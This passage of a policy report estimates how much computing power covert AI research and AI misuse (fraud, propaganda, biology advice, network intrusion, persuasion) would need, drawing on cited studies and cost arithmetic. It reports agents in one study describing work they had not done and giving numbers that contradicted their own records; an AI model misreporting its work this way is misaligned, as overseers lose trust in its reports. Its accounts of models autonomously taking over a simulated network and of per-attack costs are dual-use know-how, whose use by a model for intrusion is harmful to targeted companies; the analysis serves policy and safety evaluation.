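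Suppose a frontier training run occupies 100,000 chips for three months. An operator with 1,000 chips would need 25 years to repeat it. If an experiment a thousandth the size gave an equally reliable answer, the same operator could run one in nine days. Whitfill and Wu use a factor of 1,000 as an illustration but did not measure it.

More efficient algorithms do not remove this obstacle by themselves, as Chan and colleagues note, because they reduce the compute needed for frontier runs and experiments in the same proportion. A company that uses the saved compute to train a larger model needs larger experiments again. The small operator can avoid this by working on small models, for which 1,000 chips are plenty, but it then learns less about the most capable systems.

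A small operator's findings may also be worth less. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate, from a 2025 paper by Gundlach and others on the origins of algorithmic progress, that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, this would make frontier developers about 16 times as efficient, and small ones about 3.4 times. An operator confined to small training runs would thus gain less from the same published methods. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gap may instead exist because researchers expected to have more chips and so looked for algorithms that work at large scale. An operator who expected to stay small would have reason to look for different ones.

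The answer also affects where the chips must be. If experiments have to approach frontier size, the operator needs thousands of chips joined by fast links, and a regulator could look for the building that houses them. If small experiments are enough, the operator can scatter them across many ordinary servers, but one operator still has to decide which experiments to run and collect the results.

### The agents' share of the research budget

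Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, without additional people or chips. They follow a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, capable models add to research effort, and research effort improves the algorithms. The loop sustains acceleration if

return to research effort × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

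The paper sets the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, and estimates that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition then requires each additional point to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. At that rate, each point gained makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly another point.

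Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9 per cent per point. They start from a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain lower. But they also think the gain per point is increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

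In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain a second way, based on how a company divides its chips. A more capable model improves only the part of the research budget that goes to running agents, so the gain depends on the size of that part. Using older estimates of how far inference can make up for a less capable model, they put the gain per point at 0.15 to 0.3 times the agents' share of spending. To reach 15 per cent, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on inference for agents. At the low end of the range, even the whole budget would fall just short.

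Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research budgets companies spend on agents. They suspect that the share is still low compared with wages and experiments, but it is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

Agents may also speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose two steps each use half of a system's compute, and agents can improve only one of them. However much they improve it, the system can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in making inference faster, and smaller gains where checking takes many, such as in designing new architectures. The first kind of work is also the kind that small operators have the resources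 to do.

In the economic model, large companies also benefit from a second feedback loop. Capable systems earn revenue, which pays for more chips for agents and experiments, and these lead to still better systems. An operator that hides its research from customers and investors would not have this loop.

Some models of automated research leave out experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes advances that make agents cheaper to run from advances that shrink the share of research tasks only people can do. It examines when AI labour can replace human labour and explicitly leaves limits on experimental compute to later research. Such a model can therefore show when an automated workforce would accelerate progress, but not how many chips that would take.

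### Four agents and 32 chips

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, measured both kinds of cost in one project. They gave four agents the task of post-training a small language model. Post-training teaches a model that has already learned to predict text to follow instructions, reason and write code. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and had a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

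The agents began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with about 4 billion parameters. Their goal, given in a single sentence, was to raise the model's score on a set of six tasks as high as possible. They could use public data, but could not call outside models and use their output. No human gave them research advice. The surrounding software ran their jobs, scored the models and kept records. Zhou and colleagues then tested the result on different questions covering the same six skills, without the agents knowing that this second test existed.

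In 104 hours, the team raised the score on the hidden test from 9.2 to 48.2. The official version, post-trained by the model's maker, scored 47.9, a difference well within the margin of error. The agents' model was better at multi-step actions and code but worse at logic and mathematics. Two other official versions, which reason at length before answering, scored higher, at 50.6 and 63.0.

The agents' experiments used 3,086 GPU-hours, which would cost about $10,800 at a typical rental price of $3.49 an hour. The agents' inference cost $1,074 at list prices, or 9 per cent of the combined total. At the same rental price, $1,074 would rent about three GPUs for the whole 104 hours, compared with the 32 used for experiments.

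The four agents spent 87 per cent of their time waiting for jobs to finish and less than 4 per cent, or 15 hours in total, reasoning. GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent to give them work for less than 1 per cent of the GPU time, so faster agents would have saved little time.

In Athanor, each agent used eight GPUs for experiments and about three-quarters of one for its own inference. At that ratio, 1,000 chips support about 114 agents and 100,000 chips support about 11,400. The earlier estimate of thousands of researchers on 1,000 chips counted only the chips that run the agents. For post-training research of this kind, experiments determine how many chips the operation needs.

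Much of the experimental work was itself inference. Of the available GPU time, 54 per cent went to training, 17 per cent to generating samples from the models under development and 22 per cent to testing them. The training also included a good deal of text generation, because most of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and is adjusted according to their scores. A regulator who sorts computing jobs into training and inference would thus see a mixture of the two.

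The chips could be in different places. Each agent worked on its own server, and the agents shared results by reading each other's notes and copying saved models, which they did 57 times. The computing platform took back three of the four servers during the project. Each time, the agent resumed on a new server in 11 to 69 minutes, and the team lost a total of only 23 GPU-hours of unfinished work. An operator could move such a project between rented servers with little trouble.

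Zhou and colleagues tested a single team of agents on a very small model, and the agents relied heavily on earlier work that others had done with many more chips. The base model's maker had paid for its pre-training, and the public data included a great deal of text written by stronger models. Zhou and colleagues had improved the tools in earlier campaigns, but the reported cost covers only the last one. Agent inference would probably be a smaller share of the cost in frontier research with the same design. If each experiment cost a hundred times as much and the agents reasoned no more than before, that share would fall to about 0.1 per cent. It could be much larger in work that needs few experiments, such as writing software.

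At a 9 per cent share, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a gain in research effort of only 1 to 3 per cent for each point of capability, far below their 15 per cent threshold. The comparison is loose because a company's research budget also covers wages and much else besides post-training, but Athanor shows how little a better agent can add when most of the money goes to experiments.

### Wasted experiments and longer projects

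If better planning can replace some experiments, the split between thinking and testing is not fixed. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much GPU time agents waste, using simulated GPUs that replay recorded training runs. An agent starts a job, waits as long as the real job took and receives the real result. The researchers knew the right answer to each task in advance, so they could compare the agent's schedule with a careful one.

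In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose one of nine optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training). It had four GPUs and could launch 50 training runs. Within half an hour, it was clear that eight of the nine could not meet the stated requirements. A careful engineer would have stopped testing those eight and finished in 4 hours. The agent ran all 50 runs to the end and reached the correct answer in 19 hours.

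The run cost about $2 in tokens and about $520 in GPU time at cloud prices. The GPU price was nearly $7 per hour, twice what Zhou and colleagues assumed. At their price, the GPUs would still have cost more than 130 times as much as the tokens.

Across eight models, 52 per cent of the GPU time went to work that the answer required, 22 per cent went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the other 26 per cent. Telling agents to hurry, or to keep every GPU busy, did not solve the problem. Pakhomov and colleagues then had the agents write a plan before starting, listing the early results that would make later jobs unnecessary, and used ordinary software to carry it out. This removed more than 80 per cent of the extra time across five models. For four of the five, a run cost less than $15 in tokens and saved up to 57 GPU-hours, worth about $200 at the lower price.

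This is substitution in the sense of Whitfill and Wu's formula, since a few dollars of additional reasoning replaced a much larger amount of experimental computing. But even with no wasted GPU time, the average agent in the study would still have needed about half as much as it used to run the necessary experiments. Pakhomov and colleagues also chose their nine tasks because agents persistently wasted time on them, so the study does not measure how common such waste is. The experiments involved small models, and no agent used a physical GPU.

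*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes how one agent redesigned a type of image-recognition model over about ten weeks. The agent proposed a change, edited the code, submitted a training run and kept the change if the result improved. It ran only one experiment at a time so that each result had a clear cause. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours over roughly 150 jobs, equivalent to running less than one and a half GPUs continuously. Most substantive runs took a few hours, and the longest took six days.

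People still intervened by giving the agent access to research papers, moving it to harder datasets and telling it to try bolder ideas when it got stuck. The run produced a strong design on small image datasets and a usable one on ImageNet, a much larger standard dataset, where it remained below the best existing models. One early idea produced about 80 per cent of the improvement on the best-known small dataset. Safdar and Saadeldin also report that some decisions from small experiments carried over badly to larger ones, a difficulty Chan and colleagues raise. Safdar and Saadeldin's evidence comes from one run on one problem, with a deliberately slow procedure.

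Both real projects used a few thousand GPU-hours, Athanor over four days and the image project over ten weeks. Both are far below any proposed threshold.

### What more inference buys

Agents cost little compared with experiments, so a small operator could afford much more inference. Ten times as much inference would have raised the cost of the Athanor project from about $11,800 to $21,500. It is less clear whether this would have produced a better model.

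Progress in Athanor slowed sharply as spending rose. The best score on the development tasks rose from 16 to about 50 for the first $1,100, and to about 60 after $2,400. The final 6 points cost about $8,000. Zhou and colleagues think the main limit was a lack of varied ideas. All four agents ran on the same model, and within an hour all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source. The agents combined known methods, dropped alternatives after a few trials and never compared two data sources under otherwise identical conditions. They also rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. More copies of the same agent might have made the same choices. An agent that spent more effort checking its data might have done better, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

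More inference can also make up for a weaker model, within limits. The older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that one point on the capabilities index has the same effect as 16 to 35 per cent more inference. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need 11 to 120 times as much inference as Claude Opus 4.8 to supply the same research labour. A small operator with an older open-weight model could perhaps run 11 times as much inference for a project in which agents use a small share of the chips. But the estimate combines two studies that cover different tasks and model generations, and it cannot hold for tasks that the older model always fails.

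Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found that generous limits on time and effort were not enough for agents to solve open scientific problems. Scientists linked to US national laboratories proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers and specified what a successful study must show. Nine agents attempted each problem at the highest reasoning setting, with no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the researchers could restart it for up to five rounds. Six of the problems came with a server of eight H200 chips, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and the rest with an ordinary processor.

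None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 submissions, more than any other agent. The agents also checked their own work too leniently and reduced the scope of the research without being asked to.

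These are problems in physics, chemistry and related fields, and another AI system did the grading, so the results do not carry over directly to AI research. But they show that agents often misjudged their own results, a weakness that chips alone would not fix. In Athanor, software that the agents could not alter gave each attempt a reliable score. An operator with few chips might therefore get further on work with an automatic score, such as raising benchmark results, than on open-ended research.

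### A small project against the rest of the world

In one branch of *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a covert research project has about 500,000 H100e. The scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, about half of them in use for AI research and development. The forecasters expect the covert project to advance slowly because they regard compute as a key driver of progress.

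The chip counts are the forecasters' assumptions about a future scenario, not measurements. On these numbers, the covert project has 1/400 of the world's chips and 1/200 of those used for research. The project would move at 1/200 of the speed of all other research combined if progress were proportional to chips, or about 1/14 if progress grew with the square root of the number of chips. The gap with any one company would be smaller, because no single rival would have all the other chips.

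The forecasters add that much depends on how many of the other companies' algorithms leak to the covert project. To limit such leaks, their plan seeks progress more through adding chips than through improving algorithms. Their concern about leaks fits the measured runs, in which agents with little hardware made substantial progress by combining published models, data and methods.

The forecasters' small project would still have nearly half the chip stock that Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI in 2025, and over a hundred times as many chips as the lowest line that Baker and colleagues proposed for a large-scale operation. The forecasters think other countries would very likely detect a covert project of this size. An operator with 1,000 H100e would have one five-hundredth as many chips as that project and, by the forecasters' reasoning, would fall much further behind in developing new frontier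 systems unless it could copy what the larger companies discovered.

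## Experiments on misuse with little compute

People can use existing AI models to defraud a company, break into its network or spread propaganda, without developing their own. Whether a regulator can safely ignore such misuse depends on how much harm a small amount of inference can do, and on whether the model runs on the user's own computer or on the servers of a company that can refuse the request.

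### Fraud and propaganda on a few old chips

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much computing power four kinds of harmful campaign would need if run on open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based each campaign on real cases to keep the scale realistic. The email fraud campaign, which sends about ten messages to each of 1,000 employees, is based on a 2015 fraud that cost the network-equipment company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. The propaganda campaign is based on an operation around the Brexit referendum, in which 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks. The other two campaigns are the mass production of fake nude images for extortion and a phone scam in which a model talks to the victim in a cloned voice.

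Puri ran popular open models for text, images and speech on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. He measured the operations and memory traffic that each output took, then multiplied by the number of outputs in the campaign. Since message lengths and model sizes were uncertain, he repeated the calculation with many combinations of values and widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions. The higher upper bound allows for work he had not modelled, such as an agent that first looks up information about its targets.

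Ten V100s would have been enough for every campaign, even at the top of its range. Together they are about as fast as one to three H100s, depending on the type of arithmetic, and Puri put their second-hand price at a few thousand dollars. A single V100, or an Apple M2 Ultra, which is a desktop computer chip, could have covered much of each range.

The text campaigns need especially little compute. Puri's largest fraud scenario takes 25,000 messages of 500 tokens, or 12.5 million tokens. Epoch AI's figures for much larger models imply a rate of about 40 million tokens per H100e per day. At that rate, one H100 would generate the messages in under eight hours, for less than $30 in rent. If Puri underestimated the text a hundredfold, two or three H100s could still produce it in two weeks. For the phone scam, the speed of the chip matters more than the total amount of work, because each reply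 has to come within a second or two.

These estimates are good evidence about cost but weak evidence about harm. Human fraudsters took the $46 million, and the simulation does not show that a small model would have fooled the same employees. Puri assumes the fraudster already has access to company email accounts. His propaganda estimate leaves out the work of creating thousands of accounts and keeping the platform from closing them. He also concedes that it is not fully proven that models of this size can carry out the campaigns, but he cites a 2025 experiment in which open models with only 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

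The loss from fraud depends on whom a message reaches and how much money that person can send, so the amount of compute used is a poor guide to the harm. Puri makes a similar point against the view that limits on compute would at least stop harmful campaigns from growing. He accepts that view for mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more compute directly means more harm. But the Brexit operation was modest in size, and he describes it as thought to have influenced the vote, although the number of posts does not show that it did.

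Puri also asked whether governments could lower their thresholds. He compared the campaigns with five ordinary workloads and reported that each workload needed more computation than any of the campaigns. That looks wrong for the smaller workloads. At two operations per parameter for each token, even the smallest version of the propaganda campaign takes about 10^16 operations, ten times his highest figure for screening a company's email for a day. The comparison holds for larger workloads. He estimated that predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10^17 to 10^18 operations, at least as much as all but the largest versions of the propaganda campaign. A limit low enough to catch those versions would also catch a routine biology experiment.

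Puri expects the hardware needs to keep falling. He collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and averaged six tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The model size needed for an average score of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. But the best score on the leaderboard was only 52 per cent, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests.

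### Novices in a biology laboratory

Sastry and colleagues used the design of a new pathogen as their example of a grave harm that one copy of a model might cause. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the related concern that models could guide untrained people through laboratory work that used to require experts.

Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google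 and OpenAI. For the trial, these models ran without safety classifiers, the software that screens out dangerous requests and answers.

Four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

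Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as those without, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a small handicap, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

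Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish the core tasks. Fewer did, so the trial was too small and had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference. The pooled estimate is more informative, but Hong and colleagues did not plan that analysis in advance.

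Computing power did not limit the participants. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about 50 minutes of work for one H100 at the rate above, and some people used almost none. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers that novices could not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that much of the skill is physical and easier to learn by watching.

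The trial is a poor guide to the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. The participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, and people with biological training might get much more out of the models. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a novice acting alone would have to obtain. The participants also used the models through the companies' own servers, without protections that an ordinary customer would have to get past.

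### A simulated attack on a company network

Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so a model can do the work itself instead of advising a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

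In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to solve a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

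Estimates of the cost of an attempt differ widely. Breunig (2026) put it at $12,500 for Mythos Preview in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this figure prices all 100 million tokens as output, at $125 per million, although the list price for input is $25, so it is an upper bound.

A better estimate starts from a model whose costs are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85. That many tokens would cost far more at the list price for ordinary input, so most of them must have been cheap cache reads. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6 (Bowley, 2026, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*). If it uses the same mix of tokens, an attempt costs about $425, and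 a success by the newer version costs about $700, including failed attempts.

$425 would rent one H100 for about five days at the $3.49 an hour that Zhou and colleagues assumed. Bowley reports, from AISI's paper on the exercise, that the best Opus 4.6 run took around ten hours. If a Mythos Preview attempt took that long, it would occupy about 12 H100s. An operator with 12 chips could make two attempts a day, and one with 1,000 chips about 200. More chips would mean more victims, but 12 would be enough to take over about one network like this a day.

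In tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no particular technical skill from the operator. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), no model could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

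The same report examined 289 cybersecurity and software tasks and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. At the rate estimated above for Mythos Preview, a billion tokens would cost about $4,250, or 50 days of one H100. That is far below Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips over several months.

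Large operators have an advantage on the hardest targets. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. Breaking into one particular, difficult network may therefore require a very large budget, but an attacker willing to accept any vulnerable network can spend the same money on many cheap attempts.

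The simulation was easier than a real attack in important ways. The models started inside the network, which had no human defenders and little of the defensive software that companies often use, and they were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

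### Persuasion and reach

Propaganda seems to work only if it reaches many people, so the compute it needs depends on how many people will talk with the AI and how much each conversation can achieve.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the effect of a single conversation, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

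AI moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders: 8.2 points further than ordinary people, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised average donations by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised them by about 7 pence.

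Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

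None of this requires a fast chip. A 294-word reply is about 390 tokens, which a computer writing 20 tokens a second would finish in 20 seconds, far sooner than a debater would. If accuracy matters as little as the results suggest, a weaker model might persuade nearly as well. But all six models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were commercial systems on their providers' servers, so the experiments don't show whether a weaker model would.

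The AI wrote about 2,500 tokens per conversation in the study. At 40 million tokens per H100e per day, holding one such conversation a month with each of 10 million people would take about 21 H100s, which would rent for around $53,000 a month. This estimate leaves out the text the model reads and any hidden reasoning, but even ten times as many chips would be far fewer than the thousands in a large aggregation.

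Getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot is much harder than getting the chips to run it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation. At that rate, one conversation a month with each of 10 million people would cost £28 million a month, hundreds of times as much as the computing. Outside a study, a propagandist would have to get past the checks that platforms use to identify accounts, then find people willing to talk to a stranger for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness.

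The effect also fades. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign would probably have to keep talking to people to keep its gains, though nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

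For mass persuasion, it therefore seems to matter more whether one actor controls many accounts and audiences than whether it controls many chips. A company with millions of users already has the reach, and it can also decide which positions its model argues for. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this control over models as a separate way for influence to concentrate.

### How long misuse depends on a large provider

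Apart from Puri's simulation, these experiments used commercial models that are available only on a provider's terms. Each act of misuse needed little inference, but it needed a model that only a large company could serve. As long as that is true, the provider can monitor requests and ban users. Users no longer depend on the provider once an open-weight model is good enough for the same task.

| Use | Inference for one use | Where the models ran | Open-weight substitute by mid-2026 |
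|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud or propaganda campaign | Under 8 hours of one H100 | A single V100 | Available, though its success is unproven |
| Eight weeks of laboratory advice to a novice | Under 1 hour of one H100 | Providers' servers | Probably available |
| One attempt on the simulated network | 1 to 5 days of one H100 | Providers' servers | Not yet able to finish |
| One persuasive conversation | About 6 seconds of one H100 | Providers' servers | Untested in these experiments |

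AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It matched two leading open-weight models from Chinese companies with closed models that performed about as well. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

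CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure in July 2026 using a broader measure. It judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to be close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in the biology trial, so a novice could probably now get advice of about the same quality as in the trial from a model run without a provider. However, CAISI compared general ability, and nobody has repeated the trial with an open-weight model.

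Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that an attempt on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models. These estimates use the developers' own list prices, and a person who uses a developer's service still depends on a provider.

Someone who runs such a model alone needs a good deal of hardware. *The capability gap*, an undated online guide, lists DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill the memory of 20 H100s. Three servers of eight chips each would hold the model and rent for about $84 an hour. A ten-hour attack would then cost around $840, about 700 times the list price, unless the operator spread the cost over many simultaneous attacks. A criminal group could afford this, and 24 chips are far below any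 proposed threshold, but they are not consumer hardware.

Such a model would have to shrink more than fiftyfold to meet Puri's limit of 30 billion parameters, which would take about a year and nine months at the tenfold yearly decline he measured. Adding AISI's gap suggests a delay of a little over two years between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival on a good desktop computer. This is a rough extrapolation from benchmark scores that were much easier to reach than those of the 2026 frontier, so the true delay could well be longer.

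Extra inference may shorten the wait, because it can partly make up for a weaker model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that extra inference erodes closed models' lead. They cite a technique that let a model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini, and benchmarks on which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

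In AISI's hacking tests, by contrast, newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones did, so the gap between them can widen as budgets grow. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, with most of the steps left. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. If it lacked the skill, more tokens might not help much.

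Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, as they have recently, one with similar hacking ability would appear between August and November 2026, or between October 2026 and February 2027 at the slower pace of 2025. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat a jump as large as that of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a developer does and publishes the parameters, it will not be able to withdraw the model, monitor its users or stop them from removing its safeguards.

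## Engineering reports on bulk synthetic data

Several teams have published how much synthetic training data they generated with models, which chips they used and how long it took.

### How a model makes training data

In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model to reproduce them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example. R1 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek had an early version of R1 answer each question in a large set several times and kept only the correct answers. Adding about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks brought the total to about 805,000 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. DeepSeek used them to train a later version of R1 and six smaller models that started from other companies' published parameters. *INTELLECT-2*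 (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one of these smaller models, which has 32 billion parameters, on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition. It scored 69.9 per cent, compared with 78.6 per cent for R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and software scored them, mainly by comparing the final answer with the known one. Training then made attempts that scored above their question's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. DeepSeek's method subtracts the average, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, so right attempts get a weight of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every weight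 is zero and the model learns practically nothing from that question.

In both distillation and reinforcement learning, the model generates data by ordinary inference, because its parameters stay fixed while it writes and no attempt depends on another. Ord distinguished this inference during training from inference at deployment. The developer updates the parameters in a separate step, during which the chips have to keep exchanging data. In distillation, the developer can generate all the data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the two steps alternate because each new batch of attempts should come from the improved model.

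### The chips behind one reasoning model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Guo and colleagues show the length of the attempts only in a chart. Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens from the chart.

DeepSeek used H800 chips, which have slower links between chips than the H100 but the same peak speed in ordinary arithmetic, so each counts as one H100e. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's own statistics, an average of 1,814 of these chips generated 168 billion tokens for customers in one day in February 2025. That is about 93 million tokens per chip per day, more than twice the rate implied by Epoch's figures for OpenAI.

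10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 attempts = 5.3 million attempts

5.3 million attempts × 4,000 tokens = 21 billion tokens

21 billion tokens ÷ 93 million tokens per H100e per day = 230 H100e-days

Epoch's average length is probably too low, because Epoch worked from an early version of the paper and assumed about 8,000 steps. After step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the attempts became much longer. On the other hand, the customers' chips also had to read 608 billion tokens that day, whereas R1-Zero's mathematics questions average only 122 tokens.

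Before DeepSeek published its batch sizes, Epoch guessed them from the company's earlier work and estimated a total of about 2 trillion tokens, which was a hundred times too high. An outsider who knows the method but not the settings can evidently be wrong by that much.

DeepSeek reported using 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, which it rounds to 101,000 chip-hours, or 4,200 H100e-days. This is 18 times the 230 H100e-days calculated for generation alone. Part of the difference is the training step, which by Epoch's count took about as much arithmetic per token as generation. Much of the rest may be idle chips. The run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes, each with 8,192 attempts. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which Epoch says DeepSeek served R1, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, so a few long attempts could leave many chips idle. Generation therefore took between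 230 and 4,200 H100e-days.

The next table compares this run with DeepSeek's other work and shows how long each job would take if doubling the chips halved the time. The figure for pre-training, in which the base model first learned to predict text, comes from Epoch. The figures for the 805,000 examples and the whole run come from DeepSeek.

| Job | H100e-days | Time on 16 H100e | Time on 1,000 H100e |
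|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the 805,000 examples | 210 | 13 days | 5 hours |
| Writing R1-Zero's attempts, at the customer rate | 230 | 14 days | 6 hours |
| The whole R1-Zero run | 4,200 | 9 months | 4 days |
| Pre-training the base model | 111,000 | 19 years | 4 months |

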